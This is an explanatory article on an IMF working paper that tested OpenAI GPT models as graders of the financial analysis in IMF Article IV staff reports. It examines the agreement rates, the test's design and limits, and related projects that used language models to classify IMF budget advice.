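# The IMF's test of GPT models as reviewers of Article IV reports

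## Article IV reports and how their financial analysis is reviewed

About once a year, International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff write a report on each member country's economy. IMF economists later grade many of these reports on how well they analyze the links between the country's financial system and the rest of its economy. In *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, Ganum and Atashbar (2026) tested whether large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could do that grading. They gave several of OpenAI's GPT models the economists' questionnaire and 543 reports, then compared the models' answers with the economists'. On reports from 2024, the more advanced models agreed with the economists 71–75 percent of the time on whether a report deserved a high or low rating, and 76–81 percent of the time on yes/no questions. The models gave higher ratings than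 the economists did and struggled with open-ended questions that call for judgment.

The IMF published Ganum and Atashbar's paper on 27 February 2026. The paper gives two ranges for 2024, one for agreement on yes/no answers and one for agreement on whether a rating falls above or below a threshold. The ranges are close, but combining them into one figure would be a mistake because they measure different kinds of agreement.

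The working paper presents its authors' findings, not the IMF's. The IMF prints a notice in every paper of the series that the papers describe research in progress, are published to draw comments, and do not necessarily represent the views of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management. The paper does not commit the IMF to using a model in its reviews.

### The yearly consultation

The IMF calls its oversight of members' economies surveillance. The IMF's *2026 Comprehensive Surveillance Review*, a notice seeking outside groups' opinions, uses the term to cover monitoring members' economic and financial policies, advising on them, and overseeing the international monetary system. The legal basis for surveillance is Article IV of the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, together with a 2012 Executive Board decision. Under Article IV, each member undertakes to steer its policies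 toward orderly growth with reasonable price stability, and the IMF monitors whether it does. The yearly talks with each government are therefore called Article IV consultations.

Every Article IV consultation has to cover exchange rate, monetary, fiscal and financial sector policy, according to slides from the IMF's *Comprehensive Surveillance Review* (2025). It covers other subjects only if they significantly affect the country's balance of payments or domestic stability, so a staff report can sometimes leave out climate policy.

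Georgia's 2026 consultation followed the usual order. An IMF team led by Alejandro Hajdenberg held discussions in Tbilisi from 25 March to 7 April, and Hajdenberg closed the visit with a public statement, which the Georgian outlet GBC (2026) carried. After such a visit, the team writes a staff report for the Executive Board, whose directors represent the member governments. The IMF publishes the report only with the member's consent. GBC also reported that the Board completed Georgia's consultation in June and that the Georgian authorities agreed to the report's publication.

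The Board relies on the staff report for its discussion, the government gets an outside opinion of its policies, and investors, journalists and researchers can use the report after publication. If it omits a weakness in the banking system, all of these readers miss a possible warning, and the next report is usually a year away.

Reports can also be watered down before the Board sees them. Mühleisen (2026), in *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice*, blames the internal clearance process, in which colleagues review a draft and must approve it. Mühleisen, a former IMF official, cites assessments from 2011 and 2014 by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which found that staff tended to tone down their reviews of larger economies and that career incentives favored conformity. Those assessments are more than a decade old, and Mühleisen has no newer measure of how common the problem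 is, but proposes a regular staff survey to find out. The complaint is also about frankness toward powerful members, not about finance in particular. An economist who grades the finished report can mark it down for a missing risk, but can't tell from the text alone whether the team overlooked the risk or someone removed it.

### What a report should contain on finance

The IMF uses the term "macrofinancial coverage" for how well a staff report deals with the links between the financial system and the wider economy, including risks to the financial system as a whole and policies to address them.

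Suppose house prices fall in a country where banks have lent heavily against property. Some borrowers stop paying, and their houses are no longer worth enough to cover the debt, so the banks take losses. With less capital, the banks lend less. Firms then put off investment and households put off purchases, so growth slows and some people lose their jobs. More borrowers stop paying, more houses come up for sale, and prices fall again. Economists call this last step a feedback effect, because the slowdown that the banks helped to cause leads to further losses for them.

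A report might analyze house prices, bank capital and the growth forecast well individually but miss the links between them, which are what matter. It might also trace those links well but offer no advice about them. One suitable recommendation would be to cap the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house. Such a cap is a macroprudential policy, meaning a rule that aims to protect the financial system as a whole and not just one bank.

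The 2008 financial crisis was a chain of this sort on a world scale, starting with losses on American mortgages. Since then the IMF has expected more from the financial analysis in its reports. Its 2017 policy paper, *Approaches to Macrofinancial Surveillance in Article IV Reports*, is part of an effort that Ganum and Atashbar call mainstreaming, which means making such analysis a normal part of a staff report rather than a specialist's addition. Under the IMF's 2022 Guidance Note for Surveillance Under Article IV Consultations, as Ganum and Atashbar describe it, a report should give a view of systemic risks, consider the feedback between financial conditions and the economy, and discuss policies that suit the weaknesses it has identified. The economists' questionnaire covers much the same points.

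These dates fall within the period of the test, which used reports from 2016 to 2024. Both documents came out after the 2016 reports but in time for the teams writing the 2024 reports to use them. Changes in the reports themselves could therefore partly explain any change over the years in how well the models and the economists agree. Ganum and Atashbar raise this as a hypothesis but do not test it.

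The requirements may be changing again. The IMF's Executive Board concluded the Comprehensive Surveillance Review, its periodic review of how the IMF monitors its members, on 17 September 2026, according to McIntire's *Memo to Silvana Tenreyro* (2026). The IMF had planned to include proposals for sharpening the focus of staff reports, partly by dropping or simplifying some requirements. In October, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed a more risk-based approach to financial sector surveillance among the gains from the IMF's recent policy reviews (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026). Public discussion of the review has included little about artificial intelligence, and nothing about using it to check reports. The IMF's 2025 consultation notice and slides do not mention it. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Read Our New Backgrounder on IMF Surveillance and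 the Upcoming Review* (2026) mentions it, along with climate, as a policy area on which the IMF might advise its 191 members.

### The deeper examination: FSAPs

For a closer look at finance the IMF has a separate instrument, the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP). A yearly consultation takes in the whole economy. An FSAP examines the financial system in depth, and later consultations can take up its recommendations. Saudi Arabia had one in 2024. At the end of the country's 2026 consultation the Board noted progress on the recommendations, including a framework for managing crises and the activation of a countercyclical capital buffer, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *IMF Commends SAMA's Monetary Management and Saudi Financial Sector Resilience*. (The buffer is extra capital that banks build up in good times so that they can absorb losses in bad ones.)

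A recent FSAP gives the team a fresh and detailed study to draw on, and Ganum and Atashbar expected it to improve the staff report. Economists rated reports on countries with an FSAP in the previous five years about 0.41 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 4, than other reports from the same year. But the gap disappears in a fuller regression, which estimates the contribution of each characteristic separately, once it also accounts for the country's income group, the range of financial issues in the report and several other factors.

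FSAPs may still help the people who write the reports. If an FSAP helps a team cover more issues, a regression that holds the range of issues fixed leaves that benefit out of its estimate. The fuller regression also uses only 271 reports, while the simple comparison uses 546. Reports with a recent FSAP tend to get better ratings, but the data do not show why, and we can't safely conclude much more from the two estimates.

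### Grading the finished reports

Some drafts go through a specialized macrofinancial review, and some teams include an economist who works on finance. Both are meant to improve an individual report while the team is still writing it.

Grading comes afterwards and makes it possible to compare countries and years, because economists answer the same questions about every report in the exercise as part of an internal IMF survey. The IMF can then see whether the expectations of 2017 and 2022 have affected what its staff write. It can also find patterns that a single report would not reveal. For instance, reports that combine the consultation with an IMF lending program got ratings about 0.40 points lower than other reports from the same year. Ganum and Atashbar had predicted lower ratings for these reports because they must also cover the program in limited space. Here too the gap nearly disappears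 in the fuller regression, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

The drawback is that this review takes a lot of work. The sample contains 35 graded reports from 2016 and 133 from 2024. Each report requires three ratings and answers to 40 yes/no questions, so a full set for 2024 would contain 5,719 responses (133 × 43, calculated here from Ganum and Atashbar's figures). The ratings also need a written justification.

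Ganum and Atashbar write that an evaluator has to trace issues through the entire document, checking, for example, whether the dangers in the section on risks come up again in the section on policy advice. In the housing case, a report may describe the fall in house prices and the state of the banks, then close with advice on interest rates and the budget without mentioning mortgage lending. No search term will find that omission. To be sure of it, a grader has to read the whole report and know enough economics to recognize what is missing.

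Ganum and Atashbar call the review "resource-intensive", which seems fair, but they don't say how many hours it takes or what it costs. Their paper can show how often a model agrees with the economists, but without those figures readers can't work out how much of the economists' time a model would save.

### Language models and prompts

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by making this prediction repeatedly. Developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers people find helpful. GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer", is OpenAI's family of such models. Those in the study range from GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to GPT-5, released in August 2025.

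A prompt is the text a user gives the model to work from. For this task, it contained general instructions, definitions of what counts as a macrofinancial link, the questions, and some guidance on what to look for in each. The model received the prompt with one staff report at a time. Nobody retrained the models on IMF reports, so they graded each report using their general training, the prompt and the report itself. Because the wording of a prompt can change the answers, each result in the study applies to a particular model with a particular set of instructions.

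## How the test was set up

### The reports

The 543 reports that Ganum and Atashbar used cover seven years and three groups of countries:

| Country group | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 10 | 20 | 17 | 18 | 25 | 34 | 34 | 158 |
| Emerging markets | 15 | 31 | 36 | 30 | 32 | 54 | 61 | 259 |
| Low-income countries | 10 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 14 | 30 | 38 | 126 |
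| All | 35 | 59 | 63 | 64 | 71 | 118 | 133 | 543 |

The sample leans toward recent years, with 251 of the 543 reports (46 percent) coming from 2023 and 2024. Ganum and Atashbar left out the pandemic years, 2020 and 2021, and don't give a reason. If the models and the economists agree more in 2022 than in 2019, the data can't show when the change began.

Ganum and Atashbar write that they gave the models the "universe" of published reports, but the IMF has 191 members, so the 35 reports from 2016 must be a selection. The 133 from 2024 come much closer to full coverage. The paper doesn't explain how the early reports were chosen. If economists at first graded mainly reports on countries with large or troubled financial systems, for instance, the early results would be a poor guide to staff reports in general.

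The mix of countries also changes, which slightly affects comparisons between years. Low-income countries account for 8 of the 59 reports from 2017 and 38 of the 133 from 2024, and economists rated reports on these countries about 0.77 points lower than reports on advanced economies from the same year. Given the paper's average gaps between country groups, the change in mix from 2017 to 2024 lowers the expected rating by only about 0.08 points (calculated here).

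### From PDF to spreadsheet

Ganum and Atashbar automated the work because entering 543 reports into a chatbot by hand would have taken too long. Their program accessed the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The models ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.

For each report, the program sent the PDF and the prompt to the model. The model answered the questions, justified its answers with quotations from the report, and returned everything as an Excel file. In a later version of the prompt, Ganum and Atashbar also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer.

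The quotations make the answers easier to check. If a model answers "yes" to a question about climate risk, an economist can look up the quoted passage and see whether it is about banks or only about floods.

The prompt didn't tell the model to answer as an expert in some field, which people often do in the hope of getting more expert answers. Ganum and Atashbar instead wrote "your task is to read the pdf staff report" and left role-playing for future research. They also gave the model each report separately, so it couldn't compare a report with the others in the sample, as an economist who has read dozens of them can.

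A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so Ganum and Atashbar ran 35 reports, balanced across the three country groups, a second time to measure how much the answers changed. GPT-4.1 repeated 93 percent of its yes/no answers. Its ratings had an "accuracy" of 83 percent against its first run, which by the paper's definition means that about one in six switched between high and low. GPT-4o repeated 87 percent of its yes/no answers, and its ratings had an accuracy of 88 percent.

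The paper gives no such figures for o1 or GPT-5, so how stable their grades are is unknown. Users also have less control over how random these two models' output is. Ganum and Atashbar kept the "temperature", a setting that adjusts this randomness, the same in their repeated runs, but according to Microsoft, reasoning models such as these two don't support it.

### The questionnaire

The three ratings run from 1 to 4 in steps of 0.1. The first covers the analysis of macrofinancial links in the baseline, the team's central account of where the economy stands and where it is heading. The second covers the assessment of systemic risks and vulnerabilities, and the third covers how well the report connects those risks to its policy advice.

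For the country with falling house prices, a report earns a good first rating if it traces how weaker banks will slow lending and growth in the outcome the team expects. The second rating depends on how the report handles worse possibilities, such as a steeper fall in prices that leaves several banks short of capital. The third depends on whether the advice addresses the danger, perhaps with a limit on mortgage size.

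The overall rating is the simple average of the ratings for the three areas. Suppose a report gets 3.4 for its baseline, 3.1 for its risk assessment and 2.2 for its policy advice. Its average is 2.9, which is low because Ganum and Atashbar count only ratings of 3 and above as high. Two of its three areas were still rated high. Because the average can hide such differences, Ganum and Atashbar also compare the models with the economists on each area.

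The 40 yes/no questions are narrower. They cover the report's assessment of systemic risk, its use of FSAP findings, newer macrofinancial issues, analytical tools, the sources of weakness in the financial sector, and the areas in which the report gives policy recommendations. Some are close to simple checks of the text, such as whether the report uses financial soundness indicators (standard statistics on the health of banks). Others require more judgment. For example, to answer whether the report covers financial sector policies beyond those on a set list, the grader has to decide how much discussion counts as coverage.

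Economists' answers to the yes/no questions exist only for reports from 2022 to 2024, so the models' answers for earlier reports can't be scored. The yes/no results therefore cover at most 322 reports and 12,880 answers per model (322 × 40, calculated here), while the ratings can cover all 543 reports.

The IMF keeps the exact wording of the questions confidential. Ganum and Atashbar number them from 1 to 40, list their themes and paraphrase a few. When a model answers "yes" and an economist "no", readers who can't see the question usually can't tell whether the model misread the report or the question was vague enough to allow both answers.

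### The models

Ganum and Atashbar began with GPT-4o and changed the prompt as they moved to newer models. The table gives the models' release dates, along with input limits and training periods from Microsoft's list of Azure models. Input limits are measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Released | Type | Longest input, in tokens | Training data up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
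| GPT-4o | May 2024 | general-purpose | 128,000 | October 2023 |
| o1 | December 2024 | reasoning | 200,000 | October 2023 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | long-context | 300,000 in standard use | May 2024 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | smaller, long-context | 300,000 in standard use | May 2024 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | reasoning | 272,000 | September 2024 |

A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. This takes more time and computing but tends to help with problems that have several parts. When reviewing a staff report, a model might use those steps to list the risks in one chapter and then look for matching recommendations in another.

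GPT-4.1 is a long-context model, meaning it can take in a lot of text at once. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives it a maximum of 1 million tokens, against 128,000 for GPT-4o. Azure's standard service limited GPT-4.1 to 300,000, so the IMF test may not have had the full million available. Most staff reports probably fit within even GPT-4o's limit, which is about 96,000 words at the usual estimate of three-quarters of an English word per token, although tables and charts use up tokens too. Ganum and Atashbar don't report how long the reports were or whether any exceeded a model's limit, so it is difficult to judge how much the larger limit helped.

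GPT-4.1-mini is a version of GPT-4.1 that costs a fifth as much per token. Ganum and Atashbar tried it only on the 2024 reports. It is unclear which model they used, because the paper's text calls it GPT-4.1-mini, but a box describing the models gives a release date of July 2024, which fits an older model, GPT-4o mini. The headline results don't include the mini model, so this uncertainty doesn't affect them.

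A more important mistake in the paper is that Ganum and Atashbar describe GPT-5 as a system with a router, a component that selects either a quick reply or longer reasoning for each question, and use it to help explain GPT-5's results. The router is part of ChatGPT, the product for the general public. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), the API version is the reasoning model alone. API users set the amount of reasoning themselves, with medium effort as the default. Ganum and Atashbar tested medium and high effort.

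All these models come from OpenAI. Ganum and Atashbar write that "infrastructure constraints" kept them from testing Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, or models such as Llama and Mistral, whose weights anyone can download. They used the models that were deployed and available to them at the IMF. This is a reasonable way to find out what IMF staff could do with their own tools, but it can't show whether the tendency to rate generously is peculiar to OpenAI's models or common to language models. These constraints may have eased since, as Microsoft listed Claude, Llama and Mistral models on the same platform by mid-2026, although IMF staff may not have had access to them.

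### What the models could have memorized

Most staff reports are on the IMF's website, so some of the 543 were very likely in the models' training data. In many tests of language models this would be a serious flaw, because a model trained on the answers can score well without being able to do the task.

Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation. When prompts told the model to forecast as if from a past date, its forecasts were about as good as existing benchmarks. Its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale. The most likely explanation is that the model's training data included the past inflation figures and it couldn't avoid using them.

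The IMF test is much better protected against memorization because models are scored against the economists' grades, which are internal. Memorizing a staff report would not reveal that an economist gave it 2.4. It would also help little with the text itself, since the model is given the whole report anyway.

The training data for GPT-4o and o1 end in October 2023, before the IMF published any of the 133 reports from 2024. If familiarity with the reports had helped o1 a lot, it should have done worse on the 2024 reports. Instead, its ratings agreed with the economists' 75 percent of the time that year, more often than in any other year. This makes a large effect unlikely, but it doesn't prove that familiarity had no effect, because other things also changed between the years. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 have later training dates and may have seen some of the 2024 reports.

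Hindsight is harder to rule out. Suppose a country's banks failed in 2019, two years after IMF staff reported that they were sound. A model trained on later news might mark the report down for missing a danger that was not visible in 2017, and so might an economist who graded it after the failure.

The prompt may also have given the models some of the correct ratings. Its later version included examples of economists' write-ups for high and low ratings, and if those came from reports in the sample, the models saw the ratings for those reports. Ganum and Atashbar don't say whether they removed such reports before scoring. A few examples could hardly change an average over 133 reports by much, but excluding those reports would have been easy.

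The staff reports are public, but the economists' grades, the exact questions and the full prompt are kept secret to protect the test, so outsiders can't repeat it. An outside researcher could write a similar questionnaire and hire economists to answer it. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the IMF's figures are right.

Even the IMF will soon be unable to repeat the test exactly, because OpenAI and Microsoft are retiring the models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o1 in the company's own API. OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of GPT-5 for 11 December 2026, and of GPT-4.1 and the last versions of GPT-4o for 14 January 2027. The test ran on Azure, which has separate retirement dates. Microsoft's mid-2026 schedule listed o1, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for retirement there by the middle of October 2026, and GPT-5 for February 2027.

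## Finding facts in a report

Ganum and Atashbar scored the 40 yes/no questions by the exact match rate, the share of answers on which the model and the economist agreed. The last column is calculated here from the 2024 rates.

| Model | Exact match rate, 2024 | Exact match rate, 2022–23 | Answers out of 40 that differ from the economist's, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 75% | similar | 10 |
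| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 71.5% | 9.5 |
| o1 | 80.6% | about 77% | 7.8 |
| GPT-5 | 81.3% | 79.2% | 7.5 |

GPT-5's 79.2 percent is probably for 2023 alone, because the underlying chart is labeled "2023 and 2024". That figure is for medium effort, and the results at high effort were much the same.

The headline range of 76–81 percent covers only the three newer models. GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, scored just below that range on these questions, barely behind GPT-4.1. The two reasoning models, o1 and GPT-5, did somewhat better than both.

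At 80 percent agreement, the model and the economist differ on 8 of the 40 answers in a report. If they differ on the same 8 questions every time, an economist can answer those by hand and leave the other 32 to the model. If the questions change from report to report, anyone who needs a correct questionnaire has to check all 40 answers, because nobody knows which ones to distrust. Ganum and Atashbar found that match rates varied across questions, so the differences are at least partly concentrated in certain questions.

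The direction of the errors matters more than their number when comparing years and countries. Across the 133 reports from 2024, GPT-5 differed from the economists on about 1,000 of 5,320 answers (calculated here). If half of the differences on a question were a "yes" where the economist answered "no", and half were the reverse, the total number of "yes" answers would still be right. But if nearly all of them were an extra "yes", the IMF would conclude that its staff regularly cover a subject that they barely mention.

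Some of the disagreement with the economist arises because the models change their answers between runs. In the repeated runs, GPT-4o changed 13 percent of its yes/no answers, or about 5 in 40. When a yes/no answer changes between two runs, exactly one of the two matches the economist's, so these changes alone would account for between 2 and 3 differences per report in an average run, about a quarter of GPT-4o's 10. GPT-4.1 changed 7 percent of its answers, which would account for 1 or 2 of its 9 or 10 differences. Running each report several times and taking the majority answer might remove some of these differences.

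### Easier and harder questions

To find out what makes a match more likely, Ganum and Atashbar fitted a probit model to 24,206 answers about the 2024 reports. The probit model adds up weights for each answer's features (the kind of question, the GPT model and the country group), then uses the normal distribution, or bell curve, to convert the total into a probability.

For a factual question, the score is about 0.85, calculated here from the published probability. About 80 percent of a standard normal distribution lies below 0.85, so the estimated chance that an answer matches the economist's is 80 percent. An open-ended question has a weight of −0.30, which lowers the score to about 0.55 and the chance of a match to 71 percent. At these rates, about 8 answers would differ from the economist's in a questionnaire of 40 factual questions, and nearly 12 would differ if all 40 were open-ended.

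The gap between the two kinds of question is smaller than the paper's conclusions might suggest. Ganum and Atashbar write that a model "may be a highly reliable tool" for extracting facts, but one mismatch in five is a lot for questions of fact. Either the models miss things that are on the page, or the economists do, or many of the "factual" questions require more judgment than the label implies. The paper doesn't list which questions are of which type, so readers can't tell how much each of these contributes to the mismatches.

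The estimates by topic vary much more:

| Topic of the question | Estimated probability of a match, 2024 |
|---|---|
| General information | 97% |
| Analytical tools | 84% |
| Use of FSAP findings | 84% |
| Vulnerabilities that vary over time | 81% |
| Emerging issues | 79% |
| Policies | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities by sector | 75% |
| Systemic risk | 73% |
| Structural vulnerabilities | 62% |

The 97 percent for general information may not belong with the other figures. The data contain 182 answers per report, but 43 questions put to four models would give 172, and the paper doesn't explain the other 10. General information is also missing from its list of the themes that the 40 questions cover. Perhaps the general information questions are extra bookkeeping items, in which case the models' success on them has little bearing on the review.

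The models matched the economists far less often on structural vulnerabilities, which are lasting weaknesses such as a banking system that depends on a handful of large borrowers, than on vulnerabilities that vary over time, such as a surge in lending. A likely reason, which Ganum and Atashbar don't test, is that staff reports identify a lending boom as a danger and give figures for it, but may mention a lasting feature of the banking system only as background, leaving the reader to decide whether it is a weakness.

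Ganum and Atashbar also sorted the questions into simple and complex, with match probabilities of 81 and 56 percent. Most of this difference, which looks stronger than the one between factual and open-ended questions, comes from the three ratings, where identical answers are rare (about 7 percent) because the scale has decimals. Considered alone, simplicity adds 0.73 to the score, but it adds only 0.14 once the regression separates ratings from the other questions. Complexity seems to matter little for the yes/no questions.

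Matches were also less likely for reports on emerging markets (a weight of −0.16) and low-income countries (−0.12) than for reports on advanced economies. For a factual question, the chance of a match is about 4 and 3 percentage points lower, respectively (calculated here), or between 1 and 2 more mismatches in a questionnaire of 40 questions.

### Other financial policies and climate risk

Ganum and Atashbar describe two questions in enough detail to see how the answers came apart.

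Question A28 asks whether a report covers financial sector policies outside a set list. The models often answered "yes" and cited real passages on fintech, deposit insurance, payment systems, financial inclusion, crypto regulation or gender in finance. The economists generally answered "no" because they did not consider such mentions a "substantive discussion" of other policies.

The model found the same passage the economist would have found, so this is hard to call a failure to find facts. The two differed on how much discussion counts as coverage. Because the wording of the models' instructions is confidential, readers can't tell whether those instructions required a "substantive discussion".

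Question A15 asks whether a report covers climate-related financial risks. A report on an island economy might describe hurricane damage, the cost of rebuilding and a plan for sea walls, but never consider how a storm would affect the banks' loans to hotels. The answer for that report should be "no", because it doesn't cover financial risk. GPT-4o sometimes answered "yes" for reports like this, since any mention of a country's exposure to climate change could be enough.

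The newer models were better at keeping the two subjects apart. When they answered "yes", they cited such things as green finance, a study of banks' exposure to climate risk, or the effect of a climate event on bad loans. Most of their remaining mismatches on A15 went the other way, with the model answering "no" where the economist considered the subject covered.

The economists required more evidence for a "yes" than the models did on A28, but less than the newer models did on A15. Telling the models to demand more evidence would therefore improve their answers on A28 and worsen the newer models' answers on A15. Each question needs its own standard, preferably with one example that meets it and one that doesn't. Writing those examples would also force the economists to agree on the standard among themselves.

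The match rate doesn't show whether a model more often wrongly answers "yes", which would hide gaps in staff reports, or wrongly answers "no", which would lead economists to look for gaps that aren't there.

Ganum and Atashbar reviewed the models' justifications and saw no significant instances of outright fabrication. In the problem cases, the model cited the text correctly, but the passage didn't answer the question as the economists meant it. Ganum and Atashbar don't report how many justifications they read, so the strength of their finding is uncertain. A short program could check more completely by searching for every quotation in the report it is supposed to come from. This would catch invented quotations but not the problem in A28, where the quotation is genuine.

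### What a constant answer would score

Whether a match rate of 80 percent is good depends on how often the economists answered "yes" to each question, which Ganum and Atashbar don't publish.

A model shows skill only to the extent that it beats the constant-answer baseline, which is the score from giving every report the same answer. For example, if nearly all staff reports use financial soundness indicators, a program that always answers "yes" when asked whether a report uses them will agree with the economists nearly every time, without reading the reports.

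An invented example shows how high the baseline could be. Suppose that on half of the questions, economists answered "yes" for 90 percent of reports, and on the other half, for 30 percent. Always answering "yes" to the first half and "no" to the second would match the economists on 90 and 70 percent of answers, or 80 percent overall. A model with an 80 percent match rate would then do no better than these fixed answers. If the economists had instead split about evenly between "yes" and "no" on every question, the baseline would be near 50 percent and the same result would be impressive. The published figures are compatible with either case.

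Some indirect evidence suggests that the models' answers carry information. In one regression, Ganum and Atashbar related the economists' overall ratings to the number of "yes" answers for each report. Each additional "yes" was associated with a rating about 0.08 points higher, so 10 more would correspond to about 0.8 points, a big difference on a scale from 1 to 4. The regression uses 546 reports from all seven years, but the economists' own yes/no answers begin in 2022, so the counts for at least the earlier reports must have come from a model. If the model had given the same answers for every report, its count would not have varied and couldn't have predicted the ratings.

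This does not show that particular answers are right. A long report that covers many subjects could get more "yes" answers, both correct and mistaken, than a thin one, and economists would probably rate it higher anyway.

Publishing the share of "yes" answers would take 40 numbers. Ganum and Atashbar already refer to the questions by number to protect the wording, so confidentiality is not much of an obstacle.

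### Other projects that used models to read the reports

Several other groups have used language models to read Article IV reports, mostly to find out what budget advice the IMF gives governments. Their work shows how people have checked the models' readings, and how much the results depend on what the models are asked to find.

The largest project is by two economists at the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office and a third from the University of Virginia. *Reading the Fund* (Amgalan, Cohen-Setton and Korinek, 2025) used OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 to classify the advice in each report as tightening (raising taxes or cutting spending), loosening, neutral or unclear. Each model read the report's closing section, the staff appraisal, and classified the advice separately for the near term (the current year and the next) and the medium term (roughly two to five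 years). The paper used the majority classification, or o1's if all three models disagreed.

In a later version of the paper, Amgalan, Cohen-Setton and Korinek (2026) extended the work back to 1978, switched to newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and gave them the report's policy discussion as well as the appraisal.

In 2025, the Bretton Woods Project, a civil society group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, built a website that sorts reports by the policies they recommend. The site uses a mixture of AI and human research, according to the Project's *BWP launches IMF surveillance scanner*. (The Project is separate from the Bretton Woods Committee.) On a smaller scale, Bhasin and Loungani, in *Identifying Episodes of Fiscal Austerity*, used a language model to pick out periods of austerity from the reports and compared the result with a list that researchers had already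 compiled by hand.

| Project | Reports | Task | Check against people | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganum and Atashbar | 133 from 2024 | 40 yes/no questions on financial analysis | Economists answered the same questions for every report | 75–81% of answers match |
| Amgalan and colleagues, 2025 version | 3,115 from 1998–2023 | Direction of budget advice | Three people coded 105 cases; 86% match | 72% advise tightening in the near term, 93% in the medium term |
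| Amgalan and colleagues, 2026 version | 5,618 from 1978–2025 | Direction of budget advice | Three people coded 105 cases; over 90% match | 83% advise tightening in the near term, 93% in the medium term |
| Bretton Woods Project | 998 from 2011–2025 | Policy areas, including austerity | People took part in the research; the launch notice gives no match rate | 99% recommend austerity |
| Bhasin and Loungani | 17 OECD countries, 2004–2020 | Periods of austerity | Comparison with a hand-made list | Close agreement, with a few periods that differ |

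The match rates in *Reading the Fund* look better than those in the IMF's test of GPT models, but the tasks are too different to rank the results. Amgalan and colleagues asked for the direction of one policy, and their models read a section that staff write to state their advice. They also had three models vote, which tends to cancel out a single model's errors.

The 2025 version reports what Ganum and Atashbar left out, or something close to it. In the 105 cases that people checked, the advice was tightening in 74 percent for the near term and 87 percent for the medium term. A program that always answered "tighten" would therefore have scored about 74 and 87 percent, while the models scored 86 percent on both. The models were clearly better than a constant answer on near-term advice but no better on medium-term advice.

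These baselines are approximate. The near-term shares add up to 105 instead of 100, so they may be numbers of cases rather than percentages, which would lower the near-term baseline to about 70 percent. The paper is also unclear about whether the shares come from the human coders or the models. The medium-term result is weak either way, because the models would barely beat even a baseline a few points lower.

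The improvement from 86 to over 90 percent is also uncertain. With 105 cases, it amounts to about five reports, and the margin of error around 86 percent is roughly 7 points each way (calculated here). Amgalan and colleagues still reported 86 percent, with a slightly different set of models, in slides for a June 2026 conference, a month after the paper gave the higher figure.

People and the models disagreed here much as they did on A28. In about a third of the 2025 cases where they differed, the people found no clear recommendation in the text and the models supplied one. The match rate was only 66 percent on interest rates and other monetary policy. Amgalan and colleagues think the most likely reason is that many countries peg their currency or share one with their neighbors, so staff often have no monetary advice to give. The models seem to have had trouble answering that a report doesn't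 address the subject.

### What counts as austerity

Critics such as Joseph Stiglitz and Paul Krugman have long accused the IMF of prescribing cuts whatever the state of the economy, a habit that Amgalan and colleagues call "austerity bias" in a conference version of their paper. The Bretton Woods Project's figure of 99 percent appears to prove the charge, while the 72 percent in *Reading the Fund* appears to soften it.

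Different definitions can account for much of the gap. A report written in a recession might advise a government to spend more this year and shrink the public wage bill once the economy recovers. *Reading the Fund* would record this as loosening in the near term and tightening in the medium term. The scanner checks for austerity recommendations, including those on the wage bill, so it would probably count the report as recommending austerity.

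The two sets of results are compatible. In *Reading the Fund*, 93 percent of reports advise tightening in the medium term, so between 93 and 100 percent must advise it in at least one of the two periods, by this report's calculation. The scanner's 99 percent is within that range. The samples differ, and the scanner covers far fewer reports than the IMF publishes in 14 years, but the figures don't imply that either project misread its documents.

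The categories also differ in breadth. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF surveillance scanner to be launched this summer* (2025), the scanner uses a classification "designed by and for" civil society organizations. In 96 percent of the reports the scanner counts as austerity, the restraint came mainly from public sector changes, which include "rationalising" spending as well as freezing or cutting it. Rationalizing can mean moving money between programs without reducing the total. Advice about the composition of spending was a common source of disagreement between people and models in *Reading the Fund* because it doesn't show whether policy as a whole should tighten.

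A broad category is reasonable for a group that wants to find every report with advice to cut public services, but it is much less useful for finding change. The Bretton Woods Project's *Brace for impact* (2025) concludes from the scanner's data that the IMF's core policy direction has stayed the same for 14 years, but a label that fits 99 percent of reports can hardly show a change. Over part of the same period, Amgalan and colleagues found a shift around 2013, when staff increasingly advised advanced economies to relax their medium-term budget plans. They also found that near-term advice is countercyclical. When output rises by 1 percentage point relative to the economy's normal capacity, the probability of advice to tighten rises by about 1.5 percentage points.

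These findings still support much of the critics' case. Even by the narrower definition, most near-term advice and nearly all medium-term advice is to tighten. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office drew on *Reading the Fund* in its evaluation of the IMF's budget advice, released in December 2025. The Bretton Woods Project welcomed that evaluation in *IEO’s fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* (2026) as confirming many of civil society's own findings.

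*A Narrative Fiscal Consolidation Dataset for Sub-Saharan Africa* (2026), an IMF paper based on AI-assisted reading of staff reports from 1990 to 2024, uses a still narrower definition. It includes only budget tightening with a long-term motive, such as reducing an inherited deficit. It leaves out tightening in response to the business cycle because the aim is to measure how budget cuts affect an economy, and including cuts made because of a boom would confuse cause and effect. A report full of advice to cut spending might therefore add nothing to the dataset.

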